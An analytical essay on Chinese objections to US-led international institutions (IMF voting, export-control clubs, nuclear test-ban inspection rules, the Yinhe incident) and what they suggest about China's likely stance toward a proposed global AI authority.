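# Chinese critiques of US-dominated international institutions and what they imply for a global AI authority

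## What Beijing objects to, and what a global AI authority would do

A global AI authority is a proposed international body with some power over the development of artificial intelligence. It might set binding rules, license the most capable models or send inspectors into data centres. No such body exists as of December 2026. The idea draws on fields such as nuclear energy and civil aviation, where governments accept common rules and some outside checks. Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are American or Chinese, so an authority that bound only one country would leave the other free to do what the rules forbid. Yet ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem.

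For decades, Chinese officials and many Chinese scholars have argued that seemingly neutral international institutions end up serving American dominance. They now apply this argument to AI, and officials would bring it to any negotiation over a global AI authority. China has also started an organization of its own design, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) covers its founding treaty. China has agreed to much less with the United States. Their September 2026 deal, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in both governments' wording, created a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents but gave no one power over AI developers.

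The central word in the Chinese argument is hegemony (*baquan*). Western political scientists often use the English word neutrally for the position of a leading state, and some think a hegemon is useful. In Chinese official usage it is always an accusation that one state, nearly always the United States, dominates others through force, money, technology or rules. *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), a long critique from the state news agency Xinhua, groups the alleged offences into political, military, economic, technological and cultural ones. Academic versions focus more on how hegemony works. Zhao Minghao's *The US Strategy to Maintain Hegemony and the Future of China-US Relations* (2023) distinguishes material power from network and ideological power. Network power is probably the most relevant to institutions, since a state at the centre of a payments system or supply chain can cut others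 off without winning a vote.

### Lenders, supplier clubs and standards bodies

The oldest targets still in operation are the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for development. Both use weighted voting, in which members' votes depend mainly on their financial shares. This gives the United States more power to block decisions than to pass them. The IMF's most important decisions, including changes to the distribution of votes, need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States is the only country with more than 15 percent, so it can block them alone. It cannot pass even an ordinary decision alone. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a June 2026 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, accuses unnamed countries of delaying reform of voting shares to keep their hegemony. The usual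 defence of weighted voting is that governments will not put large sums into a fund that its borrowers control.

In a supplier club, a state's influence depends on membership. Export-control regimes are clubs of this kind, in which states whose firms make sensitive goods, such as missile parts or advanced electronics, agree to restrict sales to others. The members agree on a list of goods, and each applies it through its own licensing law. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, some forty governments decide by consensus, and China is not one of them. A non-member has no say in the rules and learns of one when a supplier refuses an order. Where a few countries make all the essential goods, they can restrict sales without a formal club. China Daily's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), a printing of the Xinhua text, complains that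 Washington lobbied the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Supporters of these regimes would concede the exclusion but defend it, because a club that admitted every buyer could not restrict sales to any of them.

Dominance is least obvious in the bodies that write technical standards. A standard is a written specification that lets products from different makers work together, or lets buyers test them in the same way. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each national member has one vote, so dominance comes from expertise and market share rather than voting power. Drafting takes years of meetings, and the companies that can spare engineers for them shape the text. A firm whose product most customers already use can present its own method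 as the natural choice for the standard, and may collect royalties on the patents that cover it.

Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, made this argument in 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal. As translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, Cai attributes American influence at ISO and the IEC to government standards bodies, technology companies and networks of experts. The translator rightly objects that Cai treats the American state and American companies as a single actor, even though the government has quarreled openly with firms such as Anthropic and Nvidia. Any country with enough engineers and customers can also gain this kind of influence, and China now has enough of both.

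### What Chinese officials defend

Chinese officials defend an international order centred on the United Nations and attack arrangements led by the United States and its allies. In February 2023, a foreign ministry spokesman called China a defender of international order and the United States its "top disrupter" (Wang Qingyun, *Spokesman*, 2023). Xinhua's writers treat the phrase "rules-based international order", which American and allied diplomats favour, as a cover for rules that suit Washington.

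China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the clearest official definitions of two further terms central to this distinction in its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), which explains Xi Jinping's programme for reforming international institutions. Sovereign equality is the UN Charter principle that states are legally equal. The ministry interprets it as including a right to take part in global decisions as an equal and a right to run domestic affairs, including the choice of social system, without outside interference. True multilateralism is Beijing's phrase for decisions that all states take, ideally through the UN, rather than rules that a group of allies makes and then presents to everyone else. The ministry asks governments to avoid "all discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements".

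Sovereign equality gives China a reason to join an AI authority and demand an equal say, because it includes the right to take part. But it also includes the right to be free of interference, so China would have a reason to turn away the authority's inspectors even if the voting were fair and China had helped to appoint them.

The line between the two orders is also less clear than the terms suggest. The IMF and the World Bank are formally part of the UN system, and China wants their shares redistributed towards economies that have grown, which would still leave votes weighted rather than give each state one vote. The UN itself is unequal, since China and the four other permanent members of the Security Council each hold a veto. A sceptic could restate China's principle as a preference for bodies in which nobody can outvote it. That description fits the Security Council well but the General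 Assembly less well, since China has one vote there like every other state, although it can often count on support from developing countries.

The Xinhua report also complains both that Washington controls institutions and that it withdraws from them. It can cite real withdrawals, including from UNESCO, the Paris climate agreement and the UN Human Rights Council. The two complaints call for different remedies. To reduce American control, China could ask for more votes or for a headquarters outside the United States. More votes would not help if the United States left, so China would also need obligations that lapse when the other side leaves, or that take effect only once both have ratified.

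Outside observers disagree about how much of the existing order Beijing wants to change. The foreign ministry denies any wish to overturn it or to build another framework outside it. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) largely accepts this, and reads the June white paper as a call to rebalance the UN system, though without major new funding. Analysts at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, are more critical, describing the Chinese alternative as a system based on authoritarian principles, in which states bargain bilaterally instead of following common rules. On Chatham House's reading, China might accept common rules for AI once it had a larger part in writing them, while on the American analysts' reading it would resist such rules whoever wrote them.

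### The powers an authority might have

How strongly China would object depends on what the authority could do. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report of the UN AI Advisory Body, ranks possible functions by institutional "hardness" and estimates how long it would take to set up each of fifteen narrower tasks. The UN Secretary-General appointed the body's experts, including two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, who served in a personal capacity. The table below uses the interim report's estimates where available. Licensing and the last column are additions.

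| Power | What the authority would do | Estimated time to set up | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Publish regular reviews of what AI can do and what risks it brings | 6–12 months | Very little |
| Capacity-building | Provide training, equipment, models and computing access to countries that lack them | 12–24 months | Money, if it is a donor |
| Standards | Agree on common tests and specifications | 12–24 months | Some room to favour its own firms' methods |
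| Binding rules | Negotiate a treaty that limits certain systems or uses | 24–36 months | Freedom to do what the treaty forbids |
| Licensing | Approve or refuse large training runs or the release of models | No estimate | The final say over its own companies |
| Inspection | Check compliance, from written declarations to visits to data centres | Over 36 months | Secrecy about chips, models and possibly military work |
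| Sanctions | Punish breaches, for example by cutting off chips | Over 36 months, for enforcement in general | Protection from pressure by other members |

Chinese objections should grow with each step down the table, because each step further limits the right to be free of interference. This is an inference from the official definition of sovereign equality. The tasks that are hardest in general are not necessarily the ones China would object to most. The UN experts ranked pooling data, computing power and talent as harder than work on standards, yet Chinese diplomats promote that kind of sharing.

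There are also degrees within each step. Verification, the means of checking that a state keeps its commitments, can start with self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposes an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", places this at the least intrusive end of the range. Chinese official texts do not condemn verification as such. The Xinhua report faults Washington for opposing a verification protocol to the treaty that bans biological weapons, so its writers approve of inspection in at least one case, though there the United States is the one resisting.

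The same 2023 proposal names three bodies as models for spreading common AI rules. Two of them, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Civil Aviation Organization, are UN agencies. The third is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich democracies founded in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. The three do similar jobs from an institutional designer's point of view, but under the Chinese distinction the task force's G7 origin counts against it. China still joined it in 2007, which suggests that origins are not always decisive. A bigger difficulty is the proposal's passing mention that future regulations may limit access to powerful AI in places that govern it inadequately. A government already subject to chip controls would see this as a new justification for supplier countries to restrict access.

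Even the UN's expert advisory body did not recommend the functions in the lower half of the table. In its 2024 final report, it said it had considered an international AI agency but was not recommending one for the time being. It acknowledged that AI might eventually need "harder functions", including monitoring, verification and enforcement.

### How to weigh Chinese sources

China's votes and treaty ratifications are better evidence of its intentions than anything its officials have written. There are few of either on AI so far, so most of the evidence is texts, which differ greatly in authority. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sorts them into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* explains her scheme. Miller judges a text's authority by "the place of the issuer in the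 institutional hierarchy", as quoted in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017).

Leaders' speeches and government white papers are the most authoritative sources. They state the official line, often in fixed phrases known as *tifa*. Analysts at RAND explain that party media repeat these phrases word for word because new wording would imply a new political assessment. A changed phrase is therefore evidence of a changed position, but it is hard to tell from unchanged wording how far negotiators may compromise. China Media Project's *When Does Xi Get a Byline* (2025) distinguishes Xi's speeches for domestic audiences from those for foreigners. The Center for American Progress finds the internal speeches especially revealing because they tell party officials what the leadership intends, whereas a white paper in English is partly meant to persuade.

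Ministry statements come next. They show the position diplomats will defend on a given issue and day, but not whether the security services or industry ministries agree with it. Party journals such as Qiushi address officials at home. A professor's signed article in Qiushi, the party's main journal, shows that its editors found the argument fit to teach, not that the government has adopted it. Cai's article appeared after a friendly summit with Donald Trump in May 2026. Its translator took it as a sign that the Chinese system is preparing for a long struggle, whatever the current mood.

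State media outlets differ in authority. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* puts People's Daily, Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV in the top tier. A People's Daily editorial represents the party's Central Committee. Commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, apparently written by the paper's international desk, rank somewhat lower. Global Times, which foreign reporters constantly quote because it is colourful, ranks far below both. Miller regards nothing in it as authoritative, because it is a commercial paper and does not speak for its parent, People's Daily.

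Researchers at think tanks attached to ministries often know which options officials are discussing, and sometimes suggest one in print. A contributor to a Brookings guide to reading about China warns that agencies and their think tanks also use publications to promote competing preferences, and that reading one text in isolation is misleading. University scholars consider a wider range of ideas and explain their reasoning more fully, so their work is the best guide to disagreement inside China, though it is a poor predictor of the next decision. Michael Swaine's *Chinese Views on Global Governance Since 2008–9* found that official texts asked only for adjustments to the existing order, while some non-authoritative writers questioned Beijing's rigid support for state sovereignty. Censorship limits what such writers can publish, so the absence of a dissenting article is weak evidence that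 nobody dissents.

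## Embargo, nuclear treaties and inspections, 1949–1997

The Chinese critique is older than China's membership of most of the institutions it concerns. When the Communist Party took power in October 1949, the defeated Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan. It kept China's seat at the United Nations, including the Security Council veto, until October 1971, so the People's Republic had no vote there for twenty-two years. Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950 against an American-led force under the UN flag, and in May 1951 the General Assembly recommended that all states stop shipping arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China. Officials in Beijing now call the UN the rightful centre of world order. Most of this change is probably due to Beijing having held the seat and the veto since 1971.

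### COCOM and the China list

The embargo ran mainly through a committee outside the UN. In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Without a treaty, mid-level officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, which each government enforced itself, as in today's supplier clubs. In September 1952 the members added a China Committee (CHINCOM) with a longer list. The gap between the two lists, called the "China differential", widened in August 1954, when members relaxed their controls on the Soviet Union, so that a British firm could sell Moscow goods that it could not sell Beijing.

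The official reason for the stricter embargo on China was the Korean War. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes COCOM as a tool for long-term competition with a rival superpower, and CHINCOM as a harsher, punitive response to China's part in the war. The best fact on the Chinese side of this argument is that the stricter list stayed in force for almost four years after the fighting stopped in July 1953.

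CHINCOM is a precedent for discriminating against China in export controls, but also for allies abandoning that discrimination. CIA analysts reported that Britain, Japan, France and West Germany were pressing for looser controls, largely because their traders wanted the business. Those four and three smaller allies also objected on principle to treating China more harshly than the Soviet bloc. In 1957 they succeeded in ending this differential. The United States kept its own total embargo until 1971 but could not make its allies do the same. A narrower differential, covering 42 items, returned in 1969 to slow China's nuclear tests. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese policy discussions of today's chip controls refer back to CHINCOM more than to COCOM.

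### From "fraud" to membership

Beijing's first sustained attack on a treaty was against the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded on 25 July 1963. The treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permits them underground. China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon and had been working on one without Soviet help since 1959, while the three powers had already carried out hundreds of tests.

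The Chinese government replied six days later. It called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons and proposed a conference of heads of government to discuss it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Harsher passages, quoted by Taiwan Today, called the treaty a "dirty fraud" by which three powers hoped to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly". The treaty left the three powers free to make, stockpile and use nuclear weapons, while a newcomer would have to give up the easiest kind of test before it had a weapon. Beijing had also warned Moscow in advance that the Soviet Union could not take on obligations on China's behalf. China was then accusing both superpowers of domination, including the Communist Soviet Union.

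China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. That day the Chinese government again called the 1963 test ban treaty a fraud, and said China would have needed no bomb if the other powers had accepted a total ban on nuclear weapons. China risked little by proposing a total ban that its rivals would never accept, so the offer is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted. But its description of the treaty was accurate, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could replace the tests they gave up with underground ones, while the other countries they asked to sign could not.

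Beijing made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with better grounds, because that treaty divides its members into two classes. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material is not diverted to bombs. Nuclear-weapon states promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, and need not admit inspectors.

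China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its first test came more than two years before the treaty's cutoff date. It still denounced the treaty for over two decades, even though joining would have given it a privileged rank. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the treaty in March 1992. The treaty's terms had not changed by then, but China's situation had. It wanted foreign reactors for a civilian nuclear programme, and suppliers wanted assurances. France, the only other recognised nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the last holdout. The government also needed to repair its standing abroad after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), call it "no coincidence"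 that Beijing's more constructive phase came during the diplomatic offensive that followed the killings.

China accepted only light obligations. Under a voluntary agreement with the IAEA, it chose which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and its military sites stayed closed. In December 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol, the agency's stronger set of rules. In it, China agreed to report its nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, according to a Chinese official text reproduced by the Nautilus Institute. The agency can therefore learn more about what China sells abroad than about what it builds at home. In an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016), Sha Zukang, who led the Chinese delegation in later nuclear talks, recalled that China had joined the treaty with a statement of reservations.

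A critic can fairly say that Beijing stopped treating the nuclear monopoly as a reason to stay out of the treaty once it was ready to use its own place in that monopoly. Chinese officials would answer that they have never stopped calling for a total ban on nuclear weapons. That is also true, but China still joined a treaty that discriminated in its favour, which fits badly with the foreign ministry's present objection to all discriminatory arrangements.

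### The search of the *Yinhe*

In mid-July 1993 the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship with a crew of 28, left China for the Persian Gulf. American intelligence agencies believed it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients of mustard gas and nerve gas, to Iran. US officials first tried to persuade Beijing quietly to turn the ship around. According to ADST's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), which draws on the recollections of American diplomats, the US ambassador protested, and the Chinese side promised to look into it, then replied that the Americans were wrong and there was nothing on the ship.

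China made the quarrel public in early August, accusing the United States of bullying. It said the ship was carrying stationery, metals and machine parts to be unloaded at Dubai, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks while US diplomats looked for a Gulf government that would let it dock for a search. China eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials led the search, Chinese officials took part and American experts assisted. The search began on 28 August. The ship was carrying 628 containers, according to the Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error*.

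The inspectors found neither chemical. On 4 September the State Department acknowledged this and called the inconvenience "unfortunate", but did not apologise. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reports that some officials privately thought the chemicals had been aboard at the start and the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. One diplomat in the ADST collection recalls a manifest from Singapore customs officers that placed the suspect container on the ship. Neither account proves that the chemicals were ever aboard. A senior official told the newspaper that it did not matter whether they had been: "What counts is that people notice we're going to act". That remark is especially useful to Chinese critics of American power.

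Within a day, China's foreign ministry demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages and mocked the United States as a "self-styled world cop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. A front-page editorial in People's Daily used the incident to charge more generally that Washington pressures sovereign states "on the grounds of unfounded intelligence reports". Washington had just imposed trade sanctions over a separate claim, that China had sent M-11 missile parts to Pakistan, and Chinese officials deliberately used the same wording about that claim. But a mistake about a ship's cargo is not evidence about missile parts.

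Chinese writers still bring up the *Yinhe* when they reject American intelligence claims. Popular Chinese histories of BeiDou, the country's satellite navigation system, often begin with the incident and say that American forces cut off the ship's GPS signal. The Los Angeles Times reports from 1993 describe the ships and aircraft in detail but don't mention a loss of GPS, so that claim is uncertain.

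The documented facts are damaging enough. One government acted on secret evidence, outside any treaty and backed by its navy, and faced no penalty for being wrong. But a search by inspectors from a third country cleared China in about a week, after weeks of angry denials had failed to do so.

### Two ways to start an inspection

Two treaties of the 1990s offered a more orderly way to handle such an accusation. China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, six months before the *Yinhe* sailed, and ratified it in April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, followed in 1996. Neither treaty has a privileged class of members. Under both, any member can request a surprise inspection on another's territory, and the request goes to an elected Executive Council in which each state has one vote. Under the chemical treaty, the inspection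 goes ahead unless the council stops it, while under the nuclear treaty the council must first approve it. Negotiators called these the "red light" and "green light" rules, respectively.

The steps below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* and the text of the test-ban treaty published by the CTBTO, the body preparing to implement it. They also draw on the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, which explains the test-ban treaty's inspection rules from the American side.

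| Step | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A member names a site and gives the information behind its concern | A member names an area and supplies data from the treaty's monitoring stations, its own technical means, or both |
| The accused state's reply | Inspectors need not wait for one | The accused has up to 72 hours to explain |
| Council's deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
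| Votes needed | Three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, to stop the inspection | At least 30 of 51 members to approve it |
| If the votes are not there | Inspectors go | Preparations stop |
| Who may not vote | Accuser and accused | Accuser and accused |
| Notice before inspectors arrive | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |

If a third of the council sides with the accuser and the rest side with the accused, the inspection goes ahead under the chemical weapons treaty, because blocking it takes three quarters of the votes. The same vote would prevent an inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty. An accused state with many friends is therefore much safer from inspection under the test-ban treaty, although neither treaty gives any state a veto.

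Once a test-ban inspection has started, the team reports within 25 days, and its work continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. Both treaties let the inspected state shield sensitive installations that are unrelated to the accusation, and both discourage frivolous requests. Under the chemical convention, the council can consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection. If that rule had applied to the *Yinhe* inspection, Washington might have had to explain itself to a council afterwards and possibly pay for the inspection.

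### What China argued for in the test-ban talks

The test-ban talks ran in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. Gill and Medeiros describe the resulting treaty as the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons. After France ended its tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and other delegations pointed this out. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, follows the negotiations clause by clause.

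China was almost alone in wanting to keep a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for uses such as excavation. Sha argued that arms control should not block civilian technology, and that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technique forever. Most other states saw a loophole for weapons laboratories. China agreed to give up such explosions under a Canadian compromise that kept the possibility in the treaty. A future review conference may consider allowing them, but it must agree by consensus, and a second conference must then agree by consensus to amend the treaty.

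The more fundamental dispute was over what evidence could justify an inspection request. The United States wanted to use data from its own "national technical means", the satellites, sensors and other equipment with which governments watch each other. China and Pakistan wanted to allow only data from the treaty's international network of monitoring stations. Sha called that network "relatively objective and just", whereas a few states controlled national means and could use them selectively. He argued that a treaty allowing evidence from national means would put most members in "an extremely unequal position". China also feared that such a provision would legitimize espionage. The *Yinhe* incident was still recent and probably strengthened the argument, though the objection would stand without it.

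China asked for a satellite network under the treaty's own control, with data for every member, so it did not object to satellites as such. Most states declined to pay for one. The proposal suggests that China was sincere, because a government that wanted only to escape detection would have had little reason to propose more sensors. A cynic may discount it because it was unlikely to pass.

The United States called the exclusion of national evidence a "treaty breaker", because its officials expected the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to tell the Senate that the treaty couldn't be verified without such evidence. The final text allows national evidence if a state has obtained it in line with international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". Governments that disliked national evidence had proposed those words. According to the Federation of American Scientists'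 analysis, the United States read them as adding no constraint. The Russians understood the clause to exclude spying. China accepted the wording and turned to the voting rule.

The United States wanted a "red light" procedure, under which inspections would go ahead unless a majority of the council objected. China, Russia, Israel, India and Pakistan wanted a "green light" procedure, under which a large majority would have to approve each inspection. They feared harassment and the exposure of military sites. The United States replied that days of political argument would let evidence decay or give a violator time to destroy it. Iran and Australia, in separate drafts, proposed two phases, with quick access first and a stricter vote before more intrusive inspection.

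In May 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed approving inspections by simple majority, which meant 26 votes on a council of 51. The United States indicated that it could accept this. Sha replied that sending inspectors was a matter of substance, which elsewhere in the treaty required two thirds, or 34 votes. Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three fifths, but the United States refused. In early August Sha made clear that China could not sign without a change, and China and the United States settled on 30 votes, midway between 26 and 34. This was the only substantive change to Ramaker's June text, which he had declared closed and refused to reopen for anyone else.

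Some evidence suggests that China's fear of abuse was more than a pretext. Austria, which had no weapons to hide and had just appealed to China to stop testing, conceded part of the point. In a speech printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), its ambassador backed a French compromise that set a stricter vote for requests based on national evidence alone, because many states had no means of gathering such evidence themselves. However, China was still exploding bombs at its Lop Nor site while it argued for slower inspections, and a state with something to hide would have asked for the same rule. Ramaker's text limited the delay by requiring inspectors to arrive within a week of a request.

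Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted the IAEA to run the test-ban treaty, but China and the United States both opposed this, and the talks produced a separate body. Its council has no permanent seats, but each region fills a third of its places based on monitoring stations, expertise and budget contributions, so the large powers can usually expect one. In practice, China did not treat sovereign equality as enough protection. Although it had an equal vote and a probable seat, it bargained until the last month over how many votes would be needed to send inspectors to Lop Nor.

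### Signed in 1996 and never ratified

China conducted its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 24 September, the second country to do so after the United States. Gill and Medeiros attribute the decision mostly to outside pressure. Japan had frozen grant aid after a Chinese test in 1995, Central Asian neighbours had protested about Lop Nor, and the treaty was popular among the developing countries that Beijing claims to speak for. The government said it stopped testing partly in response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons. It signed despite the deep reservations of China's military scientists. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, by the Chinese arms-control specialist Zou Yunhua, gives a more flattering account, in which China needed a peaceful environment for economic growth and thought the text balanced overall. The two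 explanations are compatible, because a country that depends on trade and aid is also more exposed to its neighbours' disapproval.

According to Zou, China also insisted to the end that the treaty take effect only once every state capable of testing had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. The final text requires 44 named states to ratify it first. This ensured that China would not be bound while a rival was not, but it also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty out of force.

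Several states, including China and the United States, have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but not ratified it. The US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999. Soon afterwards, The Independent reported a promise by the Chinese diplomat Sha Zukang that China would not test or otherwise violate the treaty before its own legislature ratified it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry later said that the treaty was before the National People's Congress and that China would never be the obstacle to its entry into force. The congress rarely resists the leadership, so the delay is a political choice. The usual explanation is that China will not bind itself before the United States does. Chinese officials have some grounds for grievance, since a former negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had put "great pressure" on China during the talks.

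China has meanwhile continued to build its share of the monitoring network. In October 2025 the head of the treaty's preparatory organization attended a ceremony to certify stations in Xi'an and Shanghai (Global Times 2025). Seismic data from China therefore reach other governments, but inspectors cannot follow them up because the inspection rules apply only once the treaty is in force. When the US State Department raised doubts about activity at Lop Nor in 2020, no government could seek the 30 council votes needed for an inspection to settle them.

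China has accepted a treaty under which a single accuser can start an inspection. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention less than a year after winning the "green light" rule in Geneva, which requires a vote to approve an inspection. Under the convention, one member's accusation is enough to start an inspection unless a very large majority votes to stop it. The convention imposes the same prohibition on every member, including the United States. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gives a country with a large chemical industry a strong reason to join. China has since received hundreds of routine inspections of its chemical plants.

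No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so China's consent to the "red light" procedure, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, remains untested. China was quicker to stop cooperating where no treaty bound it. According to Gill and Medeiros, it stopped submitting data to the UN's voluntary register of arms transfers in the late 1990s because the United States had listed US arms sales to Taiwan there.

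## Votes at the IMF and World Bank and rulings by international tribunals, 1980–2026

In 1980, Beijing took over China's seats at the IMF and the World Bank from the government on Taiwan. This came a year after Washington moved its recognition to Beijing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Beijing was still denouncing the Non-Proliferation Treaty for dividing states into two classes, but it said little at the time about the two lenders giving their members unequal votes. For two decades China was mainly a borrower. It took IMF loans in 1981 and 1986, and its first World Bank loan paid for university equipment. It began to object to its share of the votes later, as its economy outgrew that share.

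### How quotas become votes

Each IMF member pays in a quota that roughly reflects the size of its economy. It gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) in its quota. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, worth about $1.40. Members also share equally in a pool of "basic votes", fixed at 5.502 percent of the total.

The United States has an IMF quota of about SDR 83 billion, which gives it some 830,000 votes. China's quota of SDR 30.5 billion gives it some 305,000. Each also gets roughly 1,450 basic votes, the same number as a small island state. The United States has 16.49 percent of the total of about five million votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. China has 6.08 percent, according to *A Challenging Imperative* by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques.

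The United States can veto any IMF decision that needs 85 percent of the vote, because all the other members together hold only 83.51 percent. The threshold applies to quota changes, amendments to the fund's charter and new issues of SDRs. Loans need only a simple majority, so the United States can block changes to the distribution of power but cannot block a loan with its own votes. The Congressional Research Service cites studies suggesting that American allies get more favourable programmes than other borrowers, and therefore that Washington has influence beyond its votes.

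Other members can also combine to block a decision. The five original members of the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) hold about 14 percent of the votes, just short of a veto. With the countries that joined in 2024 and 2025, the group has about 17 percent, enough for one. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reports that the group's finance ministers and central bank governors jointly called for IMF and World Bank reform in September 2026. But a blocking coalition cannot raise any member's share, and China would need India's support to use one.

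A high threshold also makes it harder for the country that can block alone to pass what it wants. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) summarises work by the economist Dennis Leech, who measured how often each member's votes would decide an outcome. By this measure, the United States had much more power than its share of votes suggested, but its power fell steeply as the required majority rose, because many more coalitions can block what it wants at 85 percent than at a lower threshold.

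According to the Congressional Research Service, China's share of world output at market exchange rates rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024. That is nearly three times its share of the votes, the widest gap of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its voting share is also smaller than its share of output. The research service says this is by choice, because Washington has let its voting share shrink to make room for new members while keeping its veto. But at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, International Intrigue's *Is the IMF ready for reform?* gives China 18.9 percent of the world economy and the United States 15.3 percent, slightly less than the US voting share.

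### The Asian crisis and Zhou Xiaochuan's essay

In 1997 and 1998 Asian governments came to resent how the IMF used its power. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea ran short of dollars and borrowed from the fund. In return it demanded high interest rates, tight budgets and reforms that had little to do with currency, such as ending an Indonesian clove monopoly. The fund's own evaluators later agreed that some early budget targets had been too strict.

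China did not need an IMF loan during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Its capital controls had kept out much of the short-term foreign money that left its neighbours, and it held the yuan steady while their currencies fell. The IMF's leaders were promoting a charter amendment in favour of free capital movement at the time, so the crisis made China's caution about opening its capital account look wiser than the fund's advice.

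Yet when Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund in September 1997, China did not back it, probably because Japan would have led it. The United States opposed the plan, and it failed. In 2000 China joined the Chiang Mai Initiative, a network in which Asian central banks promise to lend each other dollars. At first a borrower could draw only a tenth of its credit line without an IMF programme. China and Japan wanted the IMF to vet borrowers because they expected to be the lenders, and China objected less to IMF conditions when they protected its own money.

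The next crisis began in the United States. On 23 March 2009, ten days before a G20 summit in London, China's central bank governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, published an essay called *Reform the International Monetary System*. It started from a problem the economist Robert Triffin had described in the 1960s. A country whose currency the world holds as savings must set interest rates for its own economy while also supplying other countries with money. World trade runs short of cash if it supplies too little, and foreigners begin to doubt the currency's value if it supplies too much. Without naming the dollar anywhere in the essay, Zhou proposed a reserve currency "disconnected from individual nations".

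He proposed to achieve it by expanding the SDR, which was then used mostly for dealings between governments and the IMF. Governments and companies would price trade and commodities in SDRs and issue bonds in them. The basket of currencies that sets the SDR's value would include those of all major economies. The IMF would also manage part of its members' reserves.

This last suggestion makes the essay unusual, because a senior Chinese official was offering to give real power to an international body in which the United States could veto every new issue of SDRs. China also stood to benefit. It held nearly $2 trillion in reserves, mostly in dollars, and Premier Wen Jiabao had said ten days earlier that he was worried about their safety. Exchanging some of those dollars for SDRs would have passed part of the risk to other members. With American support, the IMF issued about $250 billion of SDRs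 later that year as crisis relief, but governments kept holding their reserves in dollars.

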